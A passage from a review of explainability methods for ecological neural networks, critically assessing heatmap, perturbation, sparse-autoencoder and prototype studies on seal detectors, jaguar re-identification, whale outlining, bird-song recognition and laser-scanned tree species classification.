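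| Grad-CAM++ | Grad-CAM variant for small or overlapping animals | yes | yes | – |
| Saliency maps | Gradient of the score for every pixel | yes | – | – |
| Integrated gradients | Adds up gradients along a path from a blank picture to the real one | yes | yes | yes |
| LIME | Greys out patches and fits a simple model | yes | yes | yes |
| Image perturbation | Covers or alters regions and runs the network again | yes | yes | yes |
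| Counterfactuals | Looks for a change that would alter the answer | yes | yes | – |
| Prototypes | Shows similar examples | yes | yes | – |
| Influential instances | Traces an answer to the training pictures behind it | yes | – | – |
| Feature visualisation | Generates a picture that strongly activates a filter | yes | yes | yes |
| Network dissection | Labels filters with known concepts | yes | – | – |
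| TCAV | Tests a concept chosen by a person | yes | – | – |

The choice of method also depends on the question. To explain why a network identified a particular species, Bent and colleagues recommend CAM methods. They suggest LayerCAM where species differ in fine details such as ear tufts, and HiResCAM for small animals in aerial pictures. For borderline or wrong answers, they recommend LIME. Influential instances suit surprising errors, which may come from mislabelled training pictures. They consider pixel-level saliency maps noisy and useful mainly for a quick look. A blank in the table doesn't strictly rule out a method, since their advice on segmentation includes counterfactuals, which their overview lists only for the other two tasks.

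### What changes with transformers

Many newer image models are transformers, including many of the CLIP networks that several camera-trap systems build on. A transformer cuts the picture into square patches and represents each one by a list of numbers. In every layer, it updates each patch's list by mixing in information from the other patches, in proportions set by the attention weights. These weights can be displayed as a heatmap, but the heatmap alone does not explain the model's output.

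An attention map can mislead because a weight shows the share of a patch's signal that enters the mixture, regardless of how strong the signal is. If a patch gives a weight of 0.9 to some grass with a signal of 0.1, and a weight of 0.1 to a bird with a signal of 20, the grass contributes 0.09 and the bird 2. The bird contributes over twenty times as much, but the attention map shows the grass as nine times as important. Later layers are harder to interpret because the grass patch already contains information that earlier layers mixed in from the bird. Bent and colleagues also cite evidence that different attention patterns can sometimes produce similar outputs.

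Attention rollout accounts for the mixing of information between patches by following the attention weights through all the layers, and other methods combine the weights with gradients. Bent and colleagues consider these methods more informative than raw attention but would still check them with perturbation tests. LIME and perturbation work the same way on a transformer as on a convolutional network. CAM methods also run on transformers if the software arranges the patches as a grid, but Draelos and Carin's proof covers only convolutional networks.

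Some of these models also take instructions, which can affect their output. A CLIP-type model scores how well a picture matches a phrase, so rewording the phrase can change the score and its explanation. Segment Anything outlines the object that the user clicks on or draws a box around. Bent and colleagues advise repeating the request with slightly different clicks or boxes. If the outline of a whale changes each time, the boundary may be unclear in the picture or the model may transfer poorly to this kind of image.

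### Sparse autoencoders

Heatmaps show which parts of an image influenced the network's output but not which properties of those parts mattered, and concept methods test only the properties someone thought of. Looking at single neurons does not solve this, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these mixed signals into features that each stand for one thing.

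The transformer that Stevens and colleagues studied describes each patch by 768 numbers. Their autoencoder rewrites these numbers as a combination of features from a dictionary of 24,576, most of which are zero for any given patch. During training, it minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

where *x* is the original list of numbers, *f(x)* holds the strengths of the features and *x̂* is the list rebuilt from them. *S* penalises using many features at once, and λ sets how heavily. Training requires no labels. Afterwards, a person looks at the patches where a feature is strongest and gives it a name. If they are all blue plumage, the feature becomes "blue feathers".

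A feature's name is a hypothesis that researchers can test with the autoencoder. Stevens and colleagues took a picture that CLIP classified as a blue jay, turned down the "blue feathers" feature, rebuilt the internal signals and let the network finish its calculation. The classification changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue plumage. This is stronger evidence than a heatmap over the wing because it shows which property of the wing mattered. However, the researchers chose this example and found the feature by manual exploration.

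#### Fish and butterflies

Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on pictures of organisms, using the general-purpose network DINOv3, to see whether the features would match what biologists already know. With 56,300 unlabeled fish pictures, the autoencoder produced features for parts such as the head, the eye and the dorsal fin. The team checked these features on pictures with ten body parts outlined by hand. For seven parts, the best feature reached an average precision of at least 0.3, a lenient threshold given that 1 would be perfect. The autoencoder recovered common parts much more reliably than rare ones, which is a drawback for science because an undescribed trait is likely to be rare.

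*Heliconius* butterflies were a harder test because some subspecies of *H. erato* and *H. melpomene* look almost identical, and specialists tell them apart by small details of the wings. Beattie and colleagues trained an autoencoder on 24,800 butterfly pictures, then ranked its features by how well each separated the two species in a mimic pair, using the AUC rescaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. For all three pairs they studied, the top feature matched a known diagnostic trait: the fringe of the hindwing, the shape of its rays, or the position of the red patch on the forewing. Three to five of the top five features for each pair matched known traits. One of the top-ranked pictures was an *H. erato* mislabelled as *H. melpomene*.

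The specialist who judged the matches was a co-author, and the team states that the study describes no new trait. The features that matched nothing known could be noise or undescribed traits. They could also reflect differences in how people photographed the two species, because any feature that separates the two sets of pictures can rank highly.

#### Insects

Pahuja, Stevens and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Image-Level Morphological Trait Annotation for Organismal Images*, used the same approach to write descriptions of insects and their relatives. Their autoencoder, trained on DINOv2's representations of images from the BIOSCAN-5M collection, has one feature that responds to wings and another to antennae. For each species, the program selects features that are more common in it than in its genus and draws boxes around the parts of the image where they respond. A language model then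 describes what the boxes contain. This produced 80,000 descriptions of 19,000 pictures.

On a five-point scale, the descriptions averaged 3.91, compared with 3.15 when the language model was given the pictures without boxes. Three of the paper's authors did the rating, and they scored only 30 descriptions per version. A description can be correct without being distinctive. The published examples describe the legs of two different spiders as "thin, elongated, light brown, segmented".

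Pahuja and colleagues then trained BioCLIP, a network for recognising species, further on these descriptions. Its accuracy on field photographs of insects rose from 34.8% to 39.9%. Extra training on the species names alone raised it to 39.6%, so the trait descriptions added only 0.3 percentage points.

The method is fast enough to be practical for ecologists with access to good graphics processors. Training the autoencoder took about 11 hours, and splitting a picture into features takes a few thousandths of a second. Running the language model takes most of the time.

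#### Do the features mean what their names suggest?

A feature that fires on wings shows that the network's signals contain information about wings. A suppression test like the one on the blue jay is needed to show whether a species classifier built on the network uses that information. The names given to features may also be wrong. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) describes three common faults. A single trait can split across features, with "striped belly" becoming one feature for stripes and one for bellies. A general feature can have blind spots that more specialised features cover. Two traits that usually occur together can merge into one feature.

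Klotz and colleagues built a test for bird pictures and everyday scenes. They matched features to traits that people had labelled, allowing several features per trait. They then made pairs of synthetic pictures that differ in one trait, such as a plain or striped belly, and checked whether the matched features switched on when the stripes appeared. A feature that only tracked the typical background of striped birds would fail.

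Larger dictionaries matched the labels better but tended to respond less reliably to the edited pictures, so Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size. They also applied the evaluation measures to untrained autoencoders with random weights, and only their own two measures reliably distinguished these from the trained ones.

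## What have explanations shown about networks that find animals?

Few ecologists have applied several explanation methods to one animal detector and measured the results. Zhou and colleagues did this in 2025 for a network that finds harbor seals in drone pictures. Three more papers by overlapping teams at Duke University use pictures from the same surveys. As a result, much of the evidence about detectors comes from one national park in Alaska.

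### The seal detector

In Glacier Bay, harbor seals rest on floating ice at the glacier end of the fjords. Drones photographed the ice from 60 to 85 m up, and people drew a box around every seal. Zhou and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, on 1,744 of the 1,974 images. They used 151 others to tune it and 76 to test it.

The detector's headline score is an mAP50 (mean average precision at 50% overlap) of 0.95 on the tuning images, and it scored 0.98 on the 76 test images. The measure counts a detection as correct if the predicted box and the human-drawn box share at least half of the area they cover together. It combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of seals found, and a perfect detector scores 1.

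Both scores may be higher than the detector would achieve in a new fjord. Consecutive drone photographs overlapped by 65–70%, so the same seal can appear in several of them. The team does not mention keeping overlapping photographs together when it split the data into training and test sets, so the detector may have been tested on some of the seals it was trained on.

### Does the heat fall on the seal?

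The team made heatmaps of the test images with two CAM variants, LayerCAM and HiResCAM, and with a version of LIME adapted to detectors. It scored the heatmaps on two measures. The attribution ratio is the share of a heatmap's hot pixels that lie inside the boxes people drew. The maximum saliency hit rate is the share of boxes that contain the heatmap's hottest pixel.

| Method | Attribution ratio | Boxes containing the hottest pixel |
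|---|---|---|
| LayerCAM | 68% | 95% (125 of 132) |
| HiResCAM | 59% | 70% (92 of 132) |
| LIME, adapted to detectors | 49% | 92% (122 of 132) |

All three methods did much better than chance. The seals are tiny in these pictures, and covering about half a percent of an image often hid one, so evenly scattered heat would rarely land in a box. The ratios varied a lot between images, though, with standard deviations of 25 to 31 percentage points.

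LayerCAM's lead over HiResCAM does not show that it describes the detector better, because LayerCAM can highlight a place that, on balance, lowers the score for "seal". LayerCAM works like HiResCAM, except that it sets negative gradients to zero before it adds up the maps. If two maps have the values 3 and 2 at a cell, with gradients of 1 and −2, LayerCAM gives the cell 3, while HiResCAM gets 3 − 4 = −1 and replaces it with 0. HiResCAM's guarantee of correctness does not apply either, because this detector has several more layers after the maps the team used.

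The LIME result is the hardest to interpret. Zhou, Johnston and Bent (2026), in *Det-LIME*, report the same two percentages and give the formula behind them. After LIME has estimated the importance β of each patch, the software multiplies it by two further numbers:

$$E = \beta \times \text{overlap} \times e^{-d/(r/3)}$$

The overlap is the fraction of the patch that lies inside a detected box, *d* is a pixel's distance from the centre of the box, and *r* is the length of the box's diagonal. A patch of ice outside every box gets zero, however strongly it affected the detector. Inside a box, the last factor falls from 1 at the centre to 0.22 at the corners. This weighting makes the hottest pixel almost certain to fall inside a detected box.

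On 75 seals that both versions explained, plain LIME put 22% of its heat inside the box, compared with 52% for the weighted version. Its hottest pixel fell inside the box for 25% of the seals, compared with 96%. Zhou and colleagues present the weighting as an improvement because plain LIME often highlighted patches that mixed a seal with the ice around it. But the weighting would also remove heat from distant ice if the detector used that ice, which could hide a shortcut an ecologist would want to find.

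### Plausible, but is it faithful?

Overlap compares a heatmap with a box drawn by a person, so it mainly measures plausibility. A program that painted every detected box red without examining the network would score close to 100% on both measures for correct detections. But a faithful heatmap would score badly if the detector relied on the surrounding ice.

The boxes also only roughly match the animals' shapes. When a seal lies diagonally, the corners of its box contain ice, but heat there counts as heat on the seal. Heat just outside the box counts against the method, even if it lies on the animal's outline.

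To assess faithfulness, Zhou and colleagues altered the pictures and ran the detector again. Their program divided the area in and around a seal's box into patches and altered them one at a time, each time choosing the patch that lowered the detector's confidence most. It stopped when the confidence fell below 0.5 or it had altered 80 patches.

| Alteration | Detections removed | Average fall in confidence |
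|---|---|---|
| Plain fill | 97% | 0.97 |
| Random noise | 80% | 0.87 |
| Blur | 21% | 0.27 |

These results are good evidence that the detector needs the seal, but they don't test the heatmaps, because the program chose the patches by their effect on the detector without using the heatmaps. A deletion test would check the heatmaps, though in 2026 Zhou and colleagues still listed such tests as future work.

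The team also reported that solid black patches removed 100% of detections, and concluded that the detector does not rely mainly on colour. But that figure covers only the 40 of 76 images in which the program produced a successful edit. A black patch on pale ice may look like a seal to this detector, so the result is weak evidence about colour.

### Black ice

The detector raised few false alarms in the test images, and most were understandable. Zhou and colleagues list four dark shapes at the edges of images, one dark shape in open water, two neighbouring seals merged into one detection, and a real seal that the annotators had missed. The other errors were patches of black ice, one of which the detector labeled a seal with 0.58 confidence.

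In that case, all three heatmaps highlighted the ice. The two CAM heatmaps rule out a trigger elsewhere in the picture, but LIME's does not, because its weighting would have concentrated heat on the ice anyway. The heatmaps do not show which property of the ice misled the detector, and the Duke papers give different explanations for such errors. Zhou and colleagues blame dark, high-contrast textures, while Bent and colleagues point to a curve like that of a seal's body. Testing these ideas would require new pictures, such as black ice with straight edges or pale ice with a seal's outline.

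Another possible cause is the choice of training photographs, which a heatmap cannot show. Before training, the team removed every photograph without a seal on floating ice, because too many empty pictures can make a detector overlook animals. The detector was therefore trained only on ice from photographs that also contained a seal, and may have had few examples of black ice to learn to ignore.

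The Duke papers recommend adding pictures of bare black ice to the training set. None of them reports retraining the detector, so nobody knows how many false alarms the added pictures would remove or whether the detector would then miss more seals.

A similar remedy has worked for caribou. Serati, Foucher and Théau (2026), in *Weakly supervised framework for wildlife detection and counting in challenging Arctic environments*, trained a detector on aerial pictures of five Alaskan herds. They then ran it, collected empty patches of ground where it had reported caribou, and trained it again with those patches included. They did not use heatmaps to find the patches. The retraining improved all the models they compared, although background that resembles caribou remained a main source of error.

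The seal team could have done the same, since a list of false alarms is enough to show that black ice is a problem. Heatmaps would add something if they helped a team choose better training pictures than the list does. To test this, researchers could retrain one copy of the detector on pictures chosen from the list and another on pictures chosen with the heatmaps, then compare their errors.

### Turning seals into ice and boats

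Aghakishiyeva and colleagues used an image generator to make more realistic changes to the Glacier Bay pictures. They tested a different detector, YOLOv9, which had found 97% of the seals in the 76 test images. They used only the 44 images in which it detected a seal with a confidence of at least 0.40, so the results apply to its clearer cases.

| Edit | Edited pictures | No seal detected |
|---|---|---|
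| Seal replaced by ice or water | 44 | 82% |
| Seal replaced by a convincing boat | 20 | 50% |
| Seal pasted onto a new background | 660 | 6% |

Replacing the seals with ice or water removed all detections in 36 of the 44 pictures. The paper gives the average confidence in the other eight as 0.11, but that cannot be right, because the team counted only detections above 0.40. The figure fits an average over all 44 pictures, with the 36 without detections counted as zero, which would put the average for the other eight at about 0.59. The detector was therefore still fairly confident in those eight. Some of the detections may have been of other seals, since the generator replaced only those that had scored above 0.40, and in one picture removing a seal raised the confidence for its neighbour.

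The detector labeled 10 of the 20 convincing generated boats as seals. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues conclude that it confuses the textures and contours of boats with those of seals, and suggest adding boats to the training set. But the generator drew each boat into a seal-shaped hole, so the boats probably took on some of the seal's size and outline. The result suggests that the detector responds to outline, but it is a poor guide to how often the detector would mistake a real boat for a seal.

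To test the effect of the background, the team cut out the seals and pasted them into 15 generated scenes. The detector missed them in only 42 of 660 pictures, and 29 of those failures were on beaches, rocky ground and winter landscapes. The failure rate was 22% in those three scenes and about 2% in the other twelve, which included offices and cityscapes. The three scenes are also the most relevant, because the drones survey seals on land as well as on ice. The detector also reported seals where there were none, among clouds and studio equipment.

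The pasted seals may have been slightly too easy to find. The team widened each cut-out by three pixels to get clean edges, so each seal kept a thin rim of its original surroundings. Still, the Duke results are fairly consistent. Both detectors need the seal itself and depend much less on the scene around it. They also respond to things that share a seal's general shape or darkness, such as black ice.

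### Jaguars and their backgrounds

Other networks depend much more on the background. In *Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?*, Rueda-Toicen, Martin and colleagues (2026) studied models that recognise individual jaguars from photographs taken in the Pantanal, a wetland in Brazil. Each jaguar has a unique pattern of rosettes, so a model should be able to match two pictures of the same animal by its coat.

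The team made two versions of each test photograph, one showing only the jaguar and one in which an image generator had replaced the jaguar with plausible scenery. They measured how well a model matched pictures of the same animal in each version, then divided the background score by the jaguar score. A ratio of 1 means that the model identifies individual jaguars as well from the background as from the animals themselves.

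The 16 models' ratios of accuracy on the scenery to accuracy on the jaguars ranged from 0.52 to 1.17, and three models did better with the scenery. The most accurate model on the original photographs, which was trained specifically to identify wildlife, had a ratio of 0.59. Even the best models thus kept more than half their accuracy when the picture contained no jaguar. People probably photograph the same jaguar repeatedly in the same places, so the scenery helps identify the animal as long as it stays there.

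This ratio has an advantage over the seal heatmaps because it measures what a model can do with each part of the picture, without a heatmap or a judgment about whether it highlights the right place. The ratio requires accurate outlines of the animals, which the team produced automatically with a newer version of Segment Anything and did not correct by hand.

The difference between seals and jaguars is probably due to the task. A seal's shape is enough to tell it from ice, but all jaguars have much the same shape, so a model has to tell them apart by small details of the coat. When the right evidence is hard to use, an easy clue in the background is more useful. This suggests that checks for shortcuts are most important when a model has to tell individuals or similar species apart.

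### Outlining whales

Bent and colleagues applied LIME to a network that outlines the bodies and pectoral fins of minke, blue and humpback whales in drone pictures. They discuss four examples:

- In a picture of two whales, most of the heat fell on the animals, but some fell on the disturbed water around one of them.
- The network missed a submerged whale, and the heat over it was weak.
- It wrongly reported a whale at the edge of a picture, and LIME highlighted an object there.
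- In a picture with a boat, it outlined only the whale, and LIME gave the boat almost no importance.

The most useful finding is that the network uses disturbed water to find whales. A whale at the surface usually disturbs the water, so this helps, but it could mislead the network when a whale lies still or a boat leaves a wake. Researchers also use such outlines to measure animals, and an outline that extends into the white water would make a whale look too large.

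The submerged whale example adds little, because the network made no prediction for LIME to explain, and low contrast is an obvious reason to miss a whale under water. The boat is a single case, so it does not show that the network ignores boats in general.

This case study is much weaker evidence than the seal study because it reports no accuracy for the network, no overlap scores and no tests with altered water. An obvious next step, based on the seal experiments, would be to replace the disturbed water with calm water and check whether the outline changes.

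### Recognising birds by sound

Image networks can also learn to identify birds from spectrograms of their song, which plot time from left to right and pitch from bottom to top, with brighter areas for louder sounds. *AudioProtoPNet* (Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues, 2024) adapted the prototype network ProtoPNet from photographs to spectrograms. The adapted network covers 9,734 bird species and learned from more than 6,800 hours of recordings.

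The team first trained an ordinary network to identify the birds, then froze it and replaced only its last layer with one that holds five prototypes per species. A robin prototype can only raise the score for robins.

The team compared the result with the original network and with Perch, a leading bird-sound model from Google, on seven collections of recordings from the Americas, Hawaii and Europe. The table gives the average AUC over species, the average precision (which depends more on whether the top-ranked recordings are correct), and how often the highest-scoring species was in the recording.

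| Model | AUC | Average precision | Top species correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype network | 0.90 | 0.42 | 62% |
| Same network, ordinary last layer | 0.84 | 0.38 | 56% |
| Perch | 0.84 | 0.36 | 61% |

Here the explainable network was more accurate than the black box it came from. Heinrich and colleagues suggest one possible reason, which is that the ordinary last layer averages the whole five-second clip before classifying it, while the prototype layer can pick out a short call in a noisy recording. An ordinary layer without the averaging might have done just as well, so the prototypes may not be the reason for the improvement.

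The team checked the prototypes for two North American species in detail against what ornithologists know about each bird's sounds. For the mountain chickadee, one prototype matched the whistled song, two matched different parts of the "chick-a-dee" call, one matched the gurgling song, and the fifth responded to several unrelated sounds. For the yellow-rumped warbler, one prototype matched the most common call, two matched the song, and another mostly matched background noise.

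The calls missing from the prototypes are at least as useful to a biologist. No prototype matched the warbler's flight or alarm calls, or the chickadee's alarm and contact calls, so the network will probably miss birds that make only these sounds. A survey could then undercount a species at times when it rarely sings. An average accuracy score would not reveal this, because the labels name only the species, not the type of call. The obvious remedy is to collect more recordings of the missing calls, but Heinrich and colleagues did not test it.

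The prototypes also revealed a possible mistake in the data. One recording that closely matched the warbler's call was labelled "brown creeper", a bird with no similar call. Either the label is wrong or a warbler was calling in the background, and an ornithologist could find out which by listening. All of these findings concern just two of the 9,734 species, which the team chose as typical examples.

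The more recent *Perch 2.0* (2025) reports the best results so far on the same benchmark. Its model uses a prototype layer during training to guide an ordinary last layer, which suggests that prototypes can improve a network even when explanation is not the aim.

Prototypes have also matched expert knowledge in photographs. *Part-Set Prototypes for Explainable Mountain Gazelles Sex Classification* (2026) describes a network that tells male gazelles from females. Its most important prototypes fall on the horns, the neck and upper chest, and the middle of the body, the features field guides recommend for telling the sexes apart. Males have larger horns and heavier necks.

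Such a match is reassuring, but a network can classify well with prototypes that make no sense. *Birds look like cars* (2025) describes a network deliberately built to identify birds by comparing them with parts of cars. The network reached 85% accuracy, and in one case its strongest match was between a bird's eye and a headlight. Because high accuracy does not show that prototypes are meaningful, someone has to look at them, as Heinrich and colleagues did for the chickadee and the warbler.

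## What have explanations shown about neural networks used in forest inventories?

Explanations could be especially useful in forestry because a network's mistakes are harder to see there than, for example, when it mistakes a patch of black ice for a seal. People can't tell from a laser scan that a timber estimate is 20% too high, or that a network has identified a tree correctly for a bad reason. However, few researchers have tried explanations on inventory networks, and the most detailed evidence comes from one study of laser-scanned trees.

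### How crews make an inventory

Sweden has run a national forest inventory since 1923, and Björnberg, Ericsson and colleagues (2026), in *Improving national forest attribute maps of Sweden with machine learning*, describe how it works. The crews measure only a sample of the forest. Their plots lie along the edges of rectangles called tracts, whose sides range from 300 m in the south to 1,200 m in the north. About 60% of the plots are permanent, and crews return to them every five years. On a permanent plot, the work goes like this:

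1. The crew records the plot's position with a GPS receiver, accurate to about 5 m, and works inside a circle with a radius of 10 m.
2. They measure the diameter of every trunk thicker than 4 cm at breast height.
3. They measure the height of a random selection of the trees.
4. Allometric equations, which are regressions that estimate one property of a tree from others, convert these measurements into volume and biomass.

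For trees without a measured height, the Swedish biomass equations use diameter alone, so a network trained on plot biomass learns partly from the output of another model. If an explanation ranked signs of thick trunks first, that might reflect the equations' use of diameter as much as the forest itself.

Plots cover a tiny part of Sweden, so the country also scans its forests from aircraft. A laser scanner times the reflections of light pulses to locate the leaves, branches or ground they hit, which gives a three-dimensional cloud of points. Software reduces the points above each plot to summary numbers, such as the height below which 95% of them lie. A regression then relates these numbers to the crews' measurements and estimates the same quantities for every 12.5 m square of the map. The regression that Björnberg and colleagues use as a baseline for tree height is simple enough for a forester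 to read in full. It has a single laser variable, the 95% height, plus adjustments for the region, the scanner and whether the trees had leaves.

### Where networks enter

Neural networks can replace the regression that predicts plot attributes. They can also add information missing from the laser summaries, such as the species of each tree or signs of damage.

For plot attributes, Björnberg and colleagues compared the regressions with boosted trees and a convolutional network on 9,721 permanent plots. The boosted trees used 60 laser-scanning metrics per plot, and the network also received the same metrics for the surrounding 90 by 90 m square. The best machine learning model was more accurate than the regression on all five attributes. The network's typical error was smaller than the boosted trees' by 1.7% for trunk diameter, 2.7% for biomass and 3.0% for basal area (the total cross-section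 of the trunks per hectare). The network had no advantage for volume and was worse for height.

The team applied no explanation method, but its comparison shows that the surrounding forest helps to predict trunk thickness, which a laser can't measure well from above. The surroundings don't help to predict height, which the laser measures almost directly. A heatmap over the surroundings might have suggested the same thing, but it would not have shown whether the extra information improved the predictions.

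Researchers are actively developing networks that detect forest damage, but few of these networks have been explained. *Machine learning assisted remote forestry health assessment*, a 2023 review, describes networks that work on ordinary colour pictures and on images with many more bands of light. Straker, Magdon and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Tree Species Classification*, cite a detector that finds snow-broken trees in drone pictures. They also list earlier forestry networks that researchers explained with class activation maps. Those networks identify species from drone pictures or bark, find tree crowns, or separate leaves from wood, and none of them detects damage. *High-throughput phenotyping for climate-resilient forests*, a 2026 review of automated tree measurement, likewise finds that explanation methods are little used in its field, and calls it unsettled whether they can provide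 biological understanding.

### Naming trees from laser scans

A scanner on a tripod captures a tree in much more detail than one in an aircraft, because it is only a few metres away and can scan the stem. Straker and colleagues wanted to know which parts of a tree a neural network uses to identify its species from tripod scans.

Their data came from FOR-species20K, a public collection of 19,962 scanned trees. Several laboratories contributed scans, each from its own forests, so a network might learn to recognise a laboratory's scanner or a particular stand. The team therefore kept only species that at least three sources had scanned from the ground, which left 2,445 trees of seven European species. They also shifted every point by up to half a centimetre in a random direction, because some scanners leave regular patterns that a network could use as a shortcut.

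The team used YOLOv8, a network that takes images as input, so software flattened the laser scan of each tree into four side views from different angles. The darkness of each pixel shows how many laser points fell within it. The team trained five copies of the network on different subsets of the trees and averaged each copy's scores over the four views. On the 10% of trees held back from training, the copies named 96% correctly on average.

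The network's average F1 score was 92.5%. F1 combines the share of a species' trees that the network found with the share of its labels for that species that were right, and the average counts rare and common species equally. The score is probably optimistic, as the team acknowledges, because trees from the same source grew near each other and the random split put neighbours in both the training and the test set.

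#### Heat on what distinguishes two species

An ordinary heatmap for "spruce" may highlight branches that would also raise the score for Douglas fir. Straker and colleagues used Finer-CAM, a variant of Grad-CAM that explains the difference between two scores:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial\,(y_{c}-\gamma\,y_{c'})}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

Here *y* with subscript *c* is the score for the tree's species, *y* with subscript *c′* is the score for a similar species, and γ, which the team set to 1, sets how much the second score counts. The rest works as in Grad-CAM. If a feature map has an average gradient of 3 for spruce and 3 for Douglas fir, its weight is 0 and it adds nothing to the heatmap. If the averages are 3 and 1, its weight is 2. The team compared each species with the three that scored closest to it.

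The team made 630 heatmaps, one from each of the five copies for each of 126 pictures that all five had classified correctly. Because people can easily see what they expect in a heatmap, the team counted pixels rather than judging the heatmaps by eye. For each picture, they marked where the crown begins, and software divided the tree into stem and crown and the crown into smaller parts. The software then counted how many of the hottest pixels fell in each part.

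On average, 68.6% of the hot pixels on the tree lay in the crown and the rest on the stem, with large differences between species:

| Species | Pictures | Where the heat fell | The team's interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silver birch | 18 | Crown, mostly its base | Branches, which show most clearly there |
| European beech | 20 | Crown, mostly its top | Branches, visible along the whole crown |
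| English oak | 19 | Crown, about half of it near the edge | Fine branches |
| Norway spruce | 20 | Middle of the crown | Branches, though the exact place varied between copies |
| Scots pine | 20 | Stem more than crown | Dead branches still attached to the stem |
| Douglas fir | 20 | Crown, but with a large share on the stem | Dead branches still attached to the stem |
| European ash | 9 | Stem, often at a bend | Probably a quirk of the data |

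The average understates the importance of stems because the study does not adjust for area. A crown fills much more of the picture than a stem, so heat spread evenly over a tree would also fall mostly on the crown. If the stem takes up a tenth of the tree's pixels and gets 31% of the heat, its pixels are on average about four times as hot as the crown's.

The heatmaps are also coarse. Each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, or about a metre of the tree, so a hot cell on a pine stem may contain a dead branch, a stretch of bare trunk or both. The team inferred from looking at examples that branches were responsible.

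#### Testing the heatmaps

To check whether the heatmaps showed which pixels the network relied on, the team turned pixels white, starting with those the heatmap marked as least important, and recorded the network's score for the correct species. The score stayed steady until about 80% of the picture was white, then fell quickly. It fell sooner with heatmaps made from random weights.

This is some evidence that the hot regions matter, but the test is fairly easy to pass. The background is already white, so removing it changes nothing, and 99.5% of the hot pixels lay on or just beside the tree. Any heatmap that ranked the tree above the background would do well in the early steps. A harder test would compare removing the parts of the tree that the heatmap ranks highest with removing random parts of the tree.

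The team learned more about what the network needs by training new copies on altered pictures. Copies trained only on solid black silhouettes reached an F1 score of 78.8%, so the outline alone carries much of the information. Performance hardly changed when the pictures showed only whether each pixel contained any points, so the density of points matters little. Blurring the pictures did little harm until each pixel covered about half a metre, which is too coarse to show single branches. These results support the interpretation that branches help the network, and they don't depend on Finer-CAM. However, a network trained on silhouettes shows what information the data contain, and the original network may have used something else.

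### Would foresters use the same parts?

Up close, foresters normally identify a tree by its bark, leaves, needles or buds. None of these is visible in a picture where each pixel covers about 3 cm, so the network has to rely on features a forester might use from a distance, such as the tree's outline and branching. This comparison with human practice is Straker and colleagues' own judgment, as they did not ask any foresters to name trees from the same pictures.

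By that judgment, most of the cues are sensible. Pine and Douglas fir shed their dead lower branches slowly, so branches on the stem are a reasonable sign of either. The network's similarity scores also match how a person would compare the species, with spruce and Douglas fir scoring closest to each other. An earlier study of scanned trees by other researchers, cited by Straker and colleagues, also found the stem more important for Scots pine and the crown for spruce, but its result for birch differed.

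Ash is the exception. The hottest region was a bend in the stem in 64.4% of its heatmaps. Wind, snow or shade can bend the stem of any species, so a forester would not use a bend to identify an ash. The team suspects that bent stems are common among the ash trees in the collection and rare among similar species. A network that relied on bends would miss straight ash trees and might mistake bent trees of other species for ash.

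The percentage represents 29 of 45 heatmaps, which cover only nine trees, each explained for five copies of the network. The copies agreed with each other, but they shared most of their training data, so they would also share any shortcut. The team could test for a shortcut by checking whether the bent ash trees come from one source, and by erasing the bend from the pictures to see whether the network still classifies the trees as ash, but they report neither check.

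Even so, this is the most useful result in the study. The heatmaps pointed to a specific weakness that researchers can now test. The accuracy score did not reveal it, because the test trees came from the same sources as the training trees and shared the same quirk. The team did not retrain the network, so the heatmaps have not yet led to any change in it.

### Training a network to ignore something

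In *Improve the Deep Learning Models in Forestry Based on Explanations and Expertise*, Cheng, Doosthosseini and Kunkel (2022) explained a network with Grad-CAM, decided which parts of the pictures it should ignore, and retrained it with a penalty for using them. They described their work as the first attempt in forestry to improve networks this way.

The penalty relies on gradients. For each training picture, software makes a mask that marks pixels with no relevant information, such as the background behind a leaf. The larger the gradient at a marked pixel, the larger the penalty. Training then minimises

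$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{mask}}$$

where the first term measures wrong answers, the second is the penalty after scaling to a similar size, and λ sets its weight (1.5 or 2 in these experiments). Marking what is useless is easier than marking what matters. Outlining every diseased spot on a leaf would take an expert, while a standard program can cut out the background.

Cheng and colleagues tested the method on photographs of single leaves, mostly from crops such as peppers, tomatoes and apples. In the first task, the network had to tell real pepper leaves from copies to which the team had added transparent circles. In the others, it had to recognise diseased pepper leaves and name ten plant species. The network was AlexNet, a design from 2012. Cheng and colleagues report these accuracies:

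| Task | Without the penalty | With the penalty | Test pictures | Extra correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real or altered leaf | 81.6% | 84.5% | 592 | 17 |
| Healthy or diseased leaf | 95.5% | 95.7% | 399 | 1 |
| Ten species | 87.8% | 92.4% | 304 | 14 |

The last column, calculated from the percentages, shows that the second result means little. The gain on ten species is also smaller than it seems. When the team repeated that task on five different splits of the data, average accuracy rose only from 89.3% to 90.2%, or about three more pictures identified correctly per split.

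As intended, the heatmaps showed less heat in the corners of the pictures. For the ten species, the share of the hottest 1% of pixels that fell in the correct area rose from 81.1% to 86.1%. An increase was almost certain, because the training had penalised the network for using the other area.

The heatmaps contributed little to this study, since a researcher can decide that the background is useless without them and the program made the masks automatically. The name of the approach, feature unlearning, overstates what the team did. They trained a second network with the penalty and did not remove anything from the first. All the test pictures came from the same collection as the training pictures. Photographs from another source would be a better test, because a network that relied on the background should fail on them, while the penalised network should still work.

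The method would not transfer easily to the ash trees, because masking all the stems would remove useful cues along with the bends. Someone would have to mark each bend or, probably more simply, collect scans of straight ash trees.

### Explaining with a handful of examples

Ash was the rarest species among the pictures that Straker and colleagues explained, and forests often contain rare species. In São Paulo, city staff look for invasive trees on foot in the parks. One of the worst invaders is an Australian palm, *Archontophoenix cunninghamiana*, whose red seeds attract birds that spread it through the remaining Atlantic Forest. A survey of part of one park, Bororé, found 141 invasive trees, too few to train an ordinary network for each species.

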